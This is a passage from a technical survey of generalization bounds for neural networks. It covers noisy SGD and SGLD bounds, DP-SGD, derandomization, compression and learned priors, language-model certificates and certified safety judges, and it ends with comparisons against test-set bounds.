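| 0.02 | 1,250 | 10.2% | 4% | 14.2% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 4.1% | 25% | 29.1% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 102% |

Without noise, the residual terms vanish but the divergence is infinite. Adding enough noise to bring the divergence close to zero leaves a surrogate that has little to do with the trained network. The lowest total in this example is 14.1%, at σ = 0.022. If the distance and the flatness stay the same as n grows, the lowest total shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

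The table adds up the absolute values of the residual terms. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. If the surrogate always returns the same predictor, whatever the data, its average gap is zero and the two signed residual terms add up to the average gap of SGD, so the equation only restates the problem. Taking absolute values prevents this, but the paper also proves that in some convex problems no noise level then makes the total small.

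### Noise in every training step

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), mentioned earlier as a way to learn a private prior, puts the noise into training itself. If g_t is the minibatch gradient, η_t the step size and σ_t the standard deviation of the noise, the update is

w_t = w_{t−1} − η_t g_t + noise.

Given the current weights and the minibatch, the next weights have a Gaussian distribution, so the divergence for one step is easy to calculate. The prior for that step is a Gaussian with the same noise, centred on the current weights. The two centres are η_t‖g_t‖ apart, so the divergence is η_t²‖g_t‖²/(2σ_t²).

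The chain rule for KL divergence says that the divergence between two distributions over whole training paths is the sum of the average divergences of the individual steps. The final weights are part of the path, so their divergence can't be larger than that of the whole path. If no gradient is longer than L and the loss is between 0 and 1, the average generalization gap is therefore at most

½ √((1/n) Σ η_t²L²/σ_t²).

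Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) proved this in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, using mutual information. The bound also covers any function of the weights along the path, such as their average. It doesn't require a convex loss, but the choice of examples must not depend on the current weights. They state that the result doesn't apply to plain SGD.

With the common noise choice σ_t² = η_t and step sizes η_t = c/t, the bound after T steps is at most (L/2)√(c(1 + ln T)/n), which grows very slowly during training. With constant step sizes and noise, the divergence grows in proportion to the number of steps. At 0.5 nats per step, it reaches 3,000 nats after 6,000 steps, which gives a bound of 15.8% on the generalization gap with 60,000 examples.

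Keeping the information per step this low requires a lot of noise. At 0.5 nats per step, the standard deviation of the noise along the gradient equals the length of the gradient step. The noise is just as large in every other direction, so in a network with a million weights, the random part of the step is about 1,000 times as long as the gradient part. The network may tolerate much of this noise, but it usually fits the training data less well. For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues combined their bound with a limit on how far noisy training falls short of the best fit. The resulting bound on the excess risk is of order (d/n)^(1/4), where d is the number of weights, however long training runs, so it is loose for large models even in this easy case.

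### Predicting the gradients

A prior that expects no movement is a poor guess, since most of a gradient is predictable from other examples. Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, let the prior see a random part of the training sample and use it to forecast each minibatch gradient. The cost of a step then depends on the forecast error, which they call the *incoherence* of the gradients. If the noise has variance 2η_t/β, where β is a constant called the inverse temperature, and the forecast is off by ξ_t, the step costs βη_t‖ξ_t‖²/4 nats. (The paper's formula gives half this value, but the Gaussian formula gives the figure here.)

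These bounds work best when only one example is hidden from the prior. The prior can then exactly predict the gradient of every minibatch that doesn't contain the hidden example, so those steps add nothing to the bound. Only one minibatch in each pass through the data contains it. The bound estimates the generalization gap from the hidden example alone, and averaging over the choice of hidden example covers the whole sample.

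In their experiments on several datasets and architectures, the squared incoherence was 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradient norm. Because the bound takes a square root, this makes the bound 10 to 100 times smaller. The resulting bounds stayed non-vacuous for many more passes through the data than an earlier bound based on gradient norms. But they were tightest with small step sizes and a small β, which make it hard to reach a low training error.

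These bounds still grow as long as training continues. Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) removed this problem in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* by using the supersample of paired examples. Their prior can depend on all the examples and every coin flip but one, leaving only two possible training sets to distinguish. The outcome of the remaining flip is fixed throughout training, and each step gives some evidence about it.

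Suppose the two training sets would lead to steps that differ by one standard deviation of the noise. A prior that always predicts the midpoint adds 0.125 nats to the KL term per step, or 12.5 nats after 100 steps. A prior that starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule reaches odds of about 150 to 1 after ten steps, and from then on it predicts the steps almost perfectly. Its total KL term can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because it initially assigned the true training set probability 1/2.

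In practice one example changes a step by much less, so identifying the example takes longer. The paper reports the largest improvement late in training, and its bound did not exceed 1 even when the network overfitted badly. The result is still a bound on the average generalization gap of a noisy algorithm.

### Langevin training that fits the data perfectly

Analyzing the distribution that training approaches, instead of adding up the training steps, can also stop the bound from growing. Under suitable conditions, Langevin training approaches the Gibbs posterior G_β, with the inverse temperature β in place of λ. Harel and colleagues (2026) use a version of the second law of thermodynamics, by which the divergence of the distribution of the current weights from G_β never increases if G_β is a stationary distribution of the training process.

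Let Q_t be the distribution of the weights at time t, and suppose training starts from the prior. Writing Z for the constant that normalizes the Gibbs posterior,

KL(Q_t‖P) = KL(Q_t‖G_β) − βr(Q_t) − ln Z,

and KL(Q_t‖G_β) ≤ KL(P‖G_β) = βr(P) + ln Z.

Combining the two lines cancels Z and leaves KL(Q_t‖P) ≤ βr(P) throughout training. If predictors drawn from the prior are wrong half the time and β = n/10, the divergence is at most n/20, and the square-root bound on the gap is about 16% however long training runs.

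But a large network needs a much larger β to fit its data perfectly, and when β exceeds n this bound is typically vacuous. It also gives nearly the same answer for true labels as for random ones. Maurer and colleagues obtained a bound that can tell them apart, using an identity from statistical physics:

KL(G_β‖P) = ∫₀^β [r(G_γ) − r(G_β)] dγ.

If average training error is plotted against the inverse temperature γ, the right side is the area between that curve and the error at the final value, γ = β. At a large β, a big network fits both true and random labels, so the final training error doesn't distinguish them. As β increases from small values, where the noise is strong, the network fits true labels much sooner than random ones.

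For example, with 8,000 training examples and a final training error of zero, an area of 250 nats gives a binary-KL bound of 3.2% at 95% confidence, while 6,000 nats gives 53%. In an experiment on 8,000 MNIST digits grouped into classes 0–4 and 5–9, the training error on true labels had already fallen from 50% to 17% by β = 500.

The identity is exact for the Gibbs posterior, but SGLD only approximates that posterior in practice. For the smallest network in the experiments, Maurer and colleagues estimated that a rigorous correction would need step sizes of around 10⁻⁷, which are far too small to use. They therefore trained a second network on random labels, for which the true error is known to be 50%. They multiplied the area for the random labels by the smallest factor that raised the corresponding bound to 50%, then applied the same factor to the area for the true labels.

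The calibrated bounds were close to the test errors in the two-class experiments. They rely on the assumption that the approximation distorts both areas in the same proportion. Nobody has proved this for neural networks, so the results are predictions of the test error rather than guaranteed bounds on it.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave SGD unchanged. Alongside the real weights w_t, the proof follows an auxiliary path

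w̃_t = w̃_{t−1} − η_t g(w_{t−1}) + noise,

where the gradient g is always taken at the real weights. The noise therefore never affects training. At the end, w̃_T is just the SGD output plus all the accumulated noise, so it is the Gaussian surrogate again. Building up the noise gradually allows the proof to use the step-by-step argument for Langevin dynamics.

For a loss between 0 and 1, the average generalization gap is at most

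√((2/n) Σ (η_t²/σ_t²)·E[V_t + Γ_t]) + |flatness term|.

(The paper's theorem has 1/n where its proof gives 2/n.) The bound contains three properties of the training path:

- The *gradient variance* V_t is the average squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the gradient of the population risk at the same weights.
- The *gradient sensitivity* Γ_t measures how much the population gradient changes when the noise accumulated so far perturbs the weights.
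- The *flatness term* measures how much the same noise, at the end of training, changes the population risk compared with the empirical risk.

The sensitivity term appears because the noisy auxiliary path doesn't reveal the exact weights at which SGD computed its gradient. In Langevin training, the gradient is computed at the noisy weights, so this uncertainty doesn't arise, but the fit to the training data is worse.

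Wang and Mao (2021) removed the sensitivity term in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*. They measure how far each minibatch gradient is from one fixed average, taken over training runs as well as over data. This *gradient dispersion*, D_t, is usually somewhat larger than V_t. But it tends to fall during training, whereas the sensitivity grows as noise accumulates. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

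√((d/(4n)) Σ ln(1 + η_t²D_t/(dσ_t²))) + |flatness term|,

where d is the number of weights.

The noise levels don't affect the algorithm, so we can choose them to make the bound as small as possible. Wang and Mao do this under the assumption that the noise does not lower the population risk. Let H be the average *Hessian trace* at the final weights, the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions, which is small at a flat minimum. The average gap is then at most

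(3/2)·[(T·H/(4n)) Σ η_t²D_t]^(1/3),

where T is the number of steps. If the step size and the dispersion stay constant, doubling the number of steps raises this bound by 59%.

The formula also shows how slowly SGD must move for the bound to shrink as n grows. Suppose SGD makes one pass through the data with small batches, so that T is proportional to n. The bound doesn't shrink with the classical step size of order 1/√n, but it shrinks as n^(−1/3) with a step size of order 1/n. Neu and colleagues found the same rates, and noted that for convex losses other methods give a rate of 1/√n with the larger step size. Their bound reaches 1/√n if SGD takes about √n steps with batches of about √n examples.

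Larger batches have less gradient variance, so the bound predicts that they generalize better, although practitioners often find the opposite. Neu and colleagues say their analysis doesn't explain why SGD reaches solutions that generalize well. It takes SGD's path as given and uses its properties to bound the generalization gap.

Wang and Mao measured the dispersion during training and found that it fell, rose, and then fell again. The low point roughly separated a phase in which the network learned general patterns from one in which it memorized examples. Clipping the gradients to reduce the dispersion also reduced memorization.

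Both bounds require the user to fix the step sizes without looking at the data, which excludes methods that adapt them during training. The noise levels can't depend on the path either, though data-dependent auxiliary paths remove this restriction, as a later section explains. Because the bounds limit an average over samples and contain averages over the unknown source, they don't certify a single trained network.

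### Differentially private SGD

The earlier results on priors learned with differential privacy required *pure* privacy, the strict form of the condition, which Gaussian noise never satisfies. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), the standard method for private deep learning, satisfies a weaker form that also allows a small additive change in probability.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a maximum length ζ, sums the clipped gradients in a batch, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σζ to each coordinate. It can then use the noisy sum in an ordinary SGD step or in another update rule.

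Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, bound the *approximate max-information* of such algorithms. Any event that involves both the algorithm's output and a sample, such as the network's error on the sample being misleadingly low, has some probability p when the sample is independent of the output. If the algorithm trained on that sample, the event's probability is at most e^κ·p + b, where κ is the approximate max-information and b is a small failure probability that the user chooses.

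This gives a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior P comes from DP-SGD run on the same data:

kl(r(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + κ + ln(4√n/δ)]/n, with b = δ/2.

The prior can be the single point that DP-SGD returned. If the posterior is the same point, the KL divergence is zero instead of infinite, and the guarantee applies to one network with no noise added after training. The dependence on the data then appears in κ rather than in the KL divergence.

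The new limits on κ are tighter even for pure differential privacy. With 60,000 examples, 95% confidence and ε = 0.1, the extra term falls from about 340 nats to about 108.

For DP-SGD, the sharpest analysis assumes independent examples and a single pass through fixed-size batches that don't overlap. Under these assumptions, the simplest explicit upper bound on κ has a leading term of n/σ². With 60,000 examples in batches of 100 and σ = 10, κ is at most 687 nats. If the network has a 10% error rate on the training data, its population risk is at most 15.2% with 95% confidence.

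The leading term is 1/σ² per example, regardless of sample size. More data therefore tightens the guarantee only slightly unless the user also increases the noise, which is easier to tolerate with a larger sample.

Lampert and colleagues use a more general bound that depends only on the privacy guarantee when DP-SGD makes several passes over the data with randomly chosen batches. Random batches make it harder to tell which examples DP-SGD used, and extra passes improve the fit. The table shows their results for the networks that DP-SGD returned.

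| Dataset and training | Parameters | Empirical risk | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pass | 1.2 million | 23.8% | 33.7% |
| MNIST, several passes | 1.2 million | 16.4% | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10, several passes | 9,946 | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-10, several passes | 13.2 million | 78.2% | 84.8% |

The bounds are close to the empirical risks, but the networks perform poorly. Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes gives an error of 90%. Using the private weights as the centre of a Gaussian prior and then training a posterior without privacy helps somewhat. The largest CIFAR-10 network then has an empirical risk of 64.8% and a bound of 75.7%, whereas a prior chosen without data gives a vacuous bound. The method uses every example for both training and the bound. It covers the algorithm as run, but not SGD without clipping and noise, and Lampert and colleagues advise against treating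 their results as a guide for practitioners.

### From the posterior's average to one network

Apart from the private-SGD result, a high-probability PAC-Bayes bound for networks usually limits the average risk over the posterior, but users normally deploy a single network. Converting a bound on the average into a bound for a single network is called *derandomization*.

A *disintegrated* bound applies to a single draw from the posterior. Maurer and colleagues also state their general bound in this form. With the binary KL divergence it reads

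n·kl(r(f)‖R(f)) ≤ ln(Q(f)/P(f)) + ln(2√n/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of f from Q. The proof is even shorter than the usual one. If we multiply e^F by P(f)/Q(f) and average over draws from Q, the result is the average of e^F over the prior, and Markov's inequality does the rest.

For a single predictor f drawn from Q, the bound uses the logarithm of Q(f)/P(f) in place of the KL divergence, which is the average of that logarithm over draws from Q. If Q and P are Gaussians with the same noise level, the logarithm is normally distributed around the KL divergence with a standard deviation of √(2·KL), or 100 for a divergence of 5,000 nats. In the earlier example with 60,000 training examples and a bound of 15.4%, the bound for a single draw would usually be between 15.0% and 15.7% if the draw also had a training error of 3%.

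So the bound is only slightly larger, but it no longer holds for all posteriors at once. The user must fix the rule that turns a sample into a posterior before seeing the data, and a user who tries ten rules and keeps the best has to divide δ among them. The draw is also still a noisy copy of the trained network. If Q is the exact output of SGD from a fixed start, the ratio Q(f)/P(f) is infinite, just as the KL divergence was.

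Random initialization can make the ratio finite. If the initial weights are drawn from the prior, the rest of training is deterministic, and the steps are small enough to be reversible, then the final weights also have a probability density. This density is higher where training brings many starting points close together, and the curvature of the loss determines how much closer each step brings them. Clerico and colleagues (2025) track this density through gradient descent and obtain a disintegrated bound for its actual output. According to Maurer and colleagues, the bound sums Hessian norms over the training steps, so it increases with training time and is useful only for a limited period.

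Other methods give a guarantee for the network at the centre of the posterior. If the loss is convex in the weights, the risk at the average weights is at most the average risk, by Jensen's inequality, so the PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy networks also holds for the central network. This argument fails for neural networks because their loss is not convex in the weights.

The older solution uses margins. The *margin* of a prediction is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If noise changes every score by less than γ/4, it changes any margin by less than γ/2. So whenever the central network misclassifies an example, a noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on that example. If a noisy copy has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, the central network's margin there is below γ. The drawback is that the bound counts every training example with a margin below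 γ as an error, even if the network classifies it correctly.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) avoid margins in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*. They show that moving from the posterior Q to its centre w costs exactly

[R(w) − R(Q)] − [r(w) − r(Q)].

These are the two residual terms of the Gaussian surrogate, with their signs. If the noise raises the population risk and the empirical risk by the same amount, the terms cancel, however large the increase, whereas summing their absolute values would add both increases. The empirical change is an average over n examples, so for fixed weights and a fixed noise level it approaches the population change as n grows.

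But SGD chooses the weights after seeing the data, so the theorem must control this difference for all possible centres at once. It does so for all centres within a given radius, using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. The resulting penalty is at most the sum of two terms, which shrink as 1/√n if the noise level and the flatness stay the same. These terms depend on the radius, the noise level, and how steeply the network's outputs change and how sharply they curve as the weights change.

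The result requires a smooth loss and a smooth network. It bounds the smooth loss instead of the classification error, and its main extra term contains a constant that the theorem does not specify. Part of the guarantee also comes from outside PAC-Bayes theory, through an argument that controls a whole ball of possible weights at once. PAC-Bayes bounds were meant to replace this kind of argument, although here it has to cover only the effect of the noise, not the full risk.

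## How tight are the bounds on trained networks?

The tightest bounds for neural networks come within one or two percentage points of the test error, but nearly all of them use a prior already trained on other data to do most of the task. Without such a prior, the bounds are much looser. A strong compression bound from 2022 limits the error to 11.6% on MNIST, where the test error is about 1%, and to 58.2% on CIFAR-10. In most cases, an ordinary test set would give a lower figure.

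### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

Dziugaite and Roy split MNIST into two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images with 20 passes of SGD, which brought the training error to 0.2% or less.

They then turned each trained network into a randomized one, as described earlier, by adjusting a Gaussian mean and variance for every weight to minimize the square-root bound. This took 200,000 further gradient steps from the SGD weights, with the prior centred on the random initialization. Gradient steps can't minimize the error rate directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so they replaced it with the logistic loss, a smooth upper bound. They computed the final bound using the tighter binary-KL form.

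Nobody can compute the exact training error of such a posterior, because it is an average over infinitely many networks. Dziugaite and Roy estimated it by drawing 150,000 networks from the posterior, then added a margin of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points for sampling error. Their 96.5% confidence level accounts for the chance that the training set or the sampled networks are unrepresentative.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | SGD test error | Randomized test error | KL, nats | Bound |
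|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two of 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | vacuous |

The bound applies to the randomized network, which makes about twice as many errors as the SGD network it came from. The bound grows slowly with network size. The largest network has five times as many parameters as the one in the first row, but its bound is only 6 percentage points higher. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged that the bound is loose and noted that bounds from held-out data came to about 3%.

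The random-label result is partly a failure of optimization. A posterior equal to the prior would have had zero divergence and an error near 50%, which gives a bound of about 51%. The optimizer instead stayed close to the memorizing solution, and the training error rose only to 11%.

### Compression and learned priors

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) kept the training procedure unchanged and compressed the trained network with standard tools, which delete most of the weights and round the rest to a short list of shared values. The compressed file holds the positions of the remaining weights, the list of values, and an index into that list for each weight. Its length determines the KL divergence through a code-length prior of the kind described earlier. The user doesn't know the length in advance, but a prior spread evenly over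 all lengths up to 2⁷² bits adds only 50 nats to the KL divergence.

They also tightened the bound by adding Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. If a weight works equally well at several neighbouring values on the list, recording exactly which one it takes adds unnecessary information to the file, and the noisy version of the bound subtracts part of that information.

Zhou and colleagues obtained a 46% bound on the MNIST test error of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network whose actual test error was about 1%. With no training errors, a 46% bound corresponds to roughly 37,000 nats, or a 6.7-kilobyte file. They also gave the first non-vacuous guarantee for ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. It bounded the error at 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

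A learned prior made a much larger difference. In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained the prior's centre on half of the data, trained the posterior on all of it, and computed the certificate on the half not used to train the prior. Like Dziugaite and Roy, they minimized a PAC-Bayes bound by gradient descent, but they used cross-entropy as the smooth loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, so it has no upper limit. They raised every probability below 0.00001 to that value, which caps the loss at 11.5, and then divided the loss by 11.5.

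*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an MNIST bound of about 2.3% for the fully connected network and a test error of about 1.4%. The bound again applies only to the randomized network. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tested the network at the posterior's centre and a majority vote of 100 networks drawn from the posterior, but the bound doesn't apply to either.

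In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) returned to compression. They trained the network only within a random low-dimensional subspace of its weights, so a short list of coordinates describes everything it learned. They then rounded and encoded these coordinates. This produced the 11.6% and 58.2% bounds given at the start of this section, along with a bound of 94.6% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The bounds apply to a single compressed network with no added noise. When they used part of the data to train a starting network and encoded only the later changes, the CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2% to 16.6%.

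### Language models

Language modelling breaks two assumptions of the standard theorem, that the loss is bounded and that the examples are independent. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its usual loss, cross-entropy, has no maximum. The tokens in a document also depend on each other.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bounded the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. If the uniform part has weight α and the vocabulary has V tokens, every token gets a probability of at least α/V, so the loss can't exceed log₂(V/α) bits. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so α = 0.1 gives a maximum of 18.9 bits. At this α, mixing raises the loss by at most 0.15 bits per token. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but raises the maximum loss, and with it the bound's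 complexity term, which is proportional to the range of the loss.

To handle the dependence between tokens, they treated each document as one example. This keeps the bound valid but loosens it, because their training collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents. They trained a model of GPT-2's smallest size through a highly compressible set of weight changes and got a bound of about 12 bits per token. That is better than the 15.6 bits from guessing uniformly, but a loss of 12 bits is equivalent to choosing among some 4,000 equally likely candidates for each token.

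In a second paper from 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues counted tokens instead. The difference between each token's loss and its expected value given all the preceding text is one step of a *martingale*, a process whose next step averages zero whatever happened before. Concentration inequalities for martingales don't require independence, so the sample size n becomes the number of tokens, which is about a thousand times larger. But the resulting bound limits only the average loss on fresh next tokens drawn after the contexts in the training text, and does not cover contexts from new documents.

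Finzi and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They studied models trained with the amount of data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits after rounding, the complexity is

C = 4 × ln 2 / 20 = 0.14 nats per token,

however large the model is. A bound that depended only on C and the loss's range would not improve with scale. Their inequality also uses the variance of the loss. Up to constants, its margin is the loss's standard deviation times √C, plus the maximum loss times C.

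Larger models have less variable losses, and they can be rounded more coarsely, which takes fewer bits per parameter. Both effects shrink the margin as models grow, so the bound predicts smaller generalization gaps for larger models. The certificate applies to the rounded model and, again, only to contexts from the training text.

### Judges of language-model output

Lamb and colleagues certified the safety judges mentioned earlier, which have an easier task. Each judge classifies another model's response to a prompt as safe or unsafe, so the loss is bounded. Separate prompt–response pairs can also reasonably count as independent examples.

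Lamb and colleagues started from judges that other developers had trained for safety, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and adapted them to four benchmarks. The usual method is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Its weight changes still took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest benchmark, and every LoRA bound was vacuous. They therefore designed a far smaller adaptor, LoRA-GT, which trains between one and four numbers per layer and rounds them all with one shared scale. For the 8-billion-parameter judge Llama Guard 3, the smallest version stores its numbers and scale in 80 bits.

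The ranges below are for five judges at 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

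An 80-bit file and the code for its length take 91 bits, or 63 nats. With 792 examples and a training error of 17%, the binary-KL form gives an upper bound of 36% on the true error. On BeaverTails, with 300,000 examples, the same 63 nats add very little to the bound.

The certificate covers the rounded judge exactly as a user would deploy it. It assumes that the model being judged, its settings and the mix of prompts stay the same after certification. It also assumes that the original judge was not trained on the benchmark examples, which is hard to verify for public benchmarks. Getting tight bounds also reduces accuracy. On Egida, the adaptors with guarantees make between 1.3 and 2 times as many errors as ordinary LoRA.

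### Certificates for unmodified networks

Most of the bounds so far apply to a noisy or compressed copy of a network. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify the original by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. The original network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

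Any valid method can bound the surrogate's error. Estimating the disagreement rate requires examples that neither network trained on, but the examples don't need labels. The original network can have any architecture and training procedure.

The table gives their results at 99% confidence for a small convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.5%, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.8%. (ResNets are a widely used family of image classifiers.)

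| How they certified the surrogate | MNIST bound | CIFAR-10 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |

These bounds are much tighter than earlier ones for unmodified networks. A bound based on the size of the weights was about 300 million percent for the same MNIST network. But the best row uses an ordinary test-set bound for the surrogate, without any PAC-Bayes theory. Bazinet and colleagues also took the "unlabelled" examples from the labelled training set, setting aside roughly 11,000 images for MNIST and 9,000 for CIFAR-10. If they had kept those labels and tested the original networks directly, the bounds would have been about 0.7% and 6.6%. The method is worthwhile when new inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

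The method also gives bounds for language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, where the loss is at most 0.18. For DistilBERT, a small text model, the bound was 0.059 and the test loss was 0.012. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, which is close to vacuous, and the test loss was 0.010.

Göring and colleagues use a surrogate that needs no training. A network's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its *representation*. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar representations. They split the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. Three measured quantities then bound the error of the network trained on everything:

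- the nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the fifth part;
- how often that classifier disagrees with the four-part network;
- how often the four-part network disagrees with the full network, measured on new unlabelled images.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, these were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Including allowances for sampling error, the bound was 12.4%, and the test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%.

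This is a form of cross-validation and uses no prior or KL divergence. The nearest-neighbour step helps to diagnose what the network has learned, but it loosens the certificate. The network trained on four parts was not trained on the fifth, so its errors there bound its risk directly. If it misclassified 5% of those images, adding its disagreement with the full network to that bound would give about 8%.

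Göring and colleagues report even tighter results for representations that a network learned from other data. With DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, the nearest-neighbour classifier has an error of 20.9% on ImageNet and a bound of 23.1%. This is a test-set bound computed from about 10,000 images. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of similar photographs, the margin between the error and the bound rises from 2.2 to 5.5 percentage points. The smaller sample accounts for this increase, although Göring and colleagues attribute it to the harder setting. They used one-fifth of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images for evaluation, and their formula gives a margin of 5.5 points for 2,000 images. The bound is also computed from ImageNet-V2 images, so it doesn't certify that performance on one collection carries over to the other.

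### A certificate that fails

Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, reports MNIST error bounds near 9% for convolutional networks with test errors near 1%. Vashishtha puts the prior on possible data distributions instead of on weights, using a *Dirichlet process*, a standard prior of this kind. Training turns each data distribution into a network, so a prior and posterior over data distributions give a prior and posterior over networks. This step can't increase KL divergence, so the divergence between the two distributions over networks is at most the divergence between the two over data, which doesn't depend on the number of weights.

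That step is correct, but the divergence over data distributions is infinite here because the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training examples, which have zero probability under a prior built on a continuous distribution. The paper's theorem replaces this divergence with a smaller one, which divides the space of images into 256 cells and compares only the cells' probabilities. This gives a lower bound on the full divergence, but the proof needs an upper bound.

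For all six networks, from a linear classifier to one with 4.2 million parameters, the reported bound is exactly 8.70 percentage points above the training error.

| Network | Training error | Test error | Claimed bound | Difference between bound and training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 7.38% | 7.65% | 16.08% | 8.70 points |
| LeNet-5 | 0.65% | 1.00% | 9.35% | 8.70 points |
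| Deep convolutional network | 0.08% | 0.82% | 8.78% | 8.70 points |

The cells depend only on the images, so shuffling the labels would leave the 8.70 points unchanged. If a large network memorized the shuffled labels, the formula would give an error bound below 9%, although the true error would be 90%. The claimed bounds are therefore invalid, even though the real test errors happen to lie below them.

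### Would a test set do better?

The main objection to all these certificates is that a bound computed from a test set is simpler and usually tighter. The last column below shows the bound that 10,000 fresh labelled examples would give at 95% confidence for a predictor with the same test error. MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have test sets of that size.

| Certificate | Data and training examples | What it covers | Test error | Bound | Test-set bound |
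|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | Binary MNIST, 55,000 | Randomized network | 3.4% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | MNIST, 60,000 | Compressed network | about 1% | 46% | 1.3% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST, 60,000 | Randomized network | about 1.4% | about 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Lotfi and colleagues (2022) | MNIST, 60,000 | Compressed network | about 1% | 11.6% | 1.3% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Unmodified network | 5.8% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
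| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 50,000 | Unmodified network | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.8% |
| Lamb and colleagues, best judge | BeaverTails, 300,567 | Rounded judge | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.1% |

The certificate is tighter than the test-set bound only for the judge, because the judge's adaptor is tiny and the certificate uses 300,000 examples. Holding out a tenth of those examples would give a bound of 16.7%, so the two methods are about equal in this case.

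A related criticism is that most of the learning behind the tight PAC-Bayes bounds happens when the prior is trained. Bazinet and colleagues, for example, trained the prior's centre for their PAC-Bayes surrogates on 20% of the MNIST training data and on 60 or 70% of CIFAR-10's. The final divergences between posterior and prior were 4.7 and 1.6 nats, compared with more than 5,000 for Dziugaite and Roy. Divergences this small mean that the posterior is almost the same as the prior, so the remaining examples serve as a test set for an already trained network. The same was true of their compressed CIFAR-10 surrogates. After an extensive search over settings, the best bound came from changes of about 30 bytes, which improved the pretrained network only marginally, if at all.

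If the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero and the binary-KL bound is an ordinary test-set bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term. With 30,000 examples, that term is 5.8 nats larger.

The usual reply is that a test set takes examples away from training, which matters most when there are few of them. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong et al., 2021) examined this case with samples of around 30 examples. It used artificial one-dimensional problems, simple enough for a computer to search for the best prior and even the best form of the bound across many similar tasks. This setting was about as favourable to PAC-Bayes as possible.

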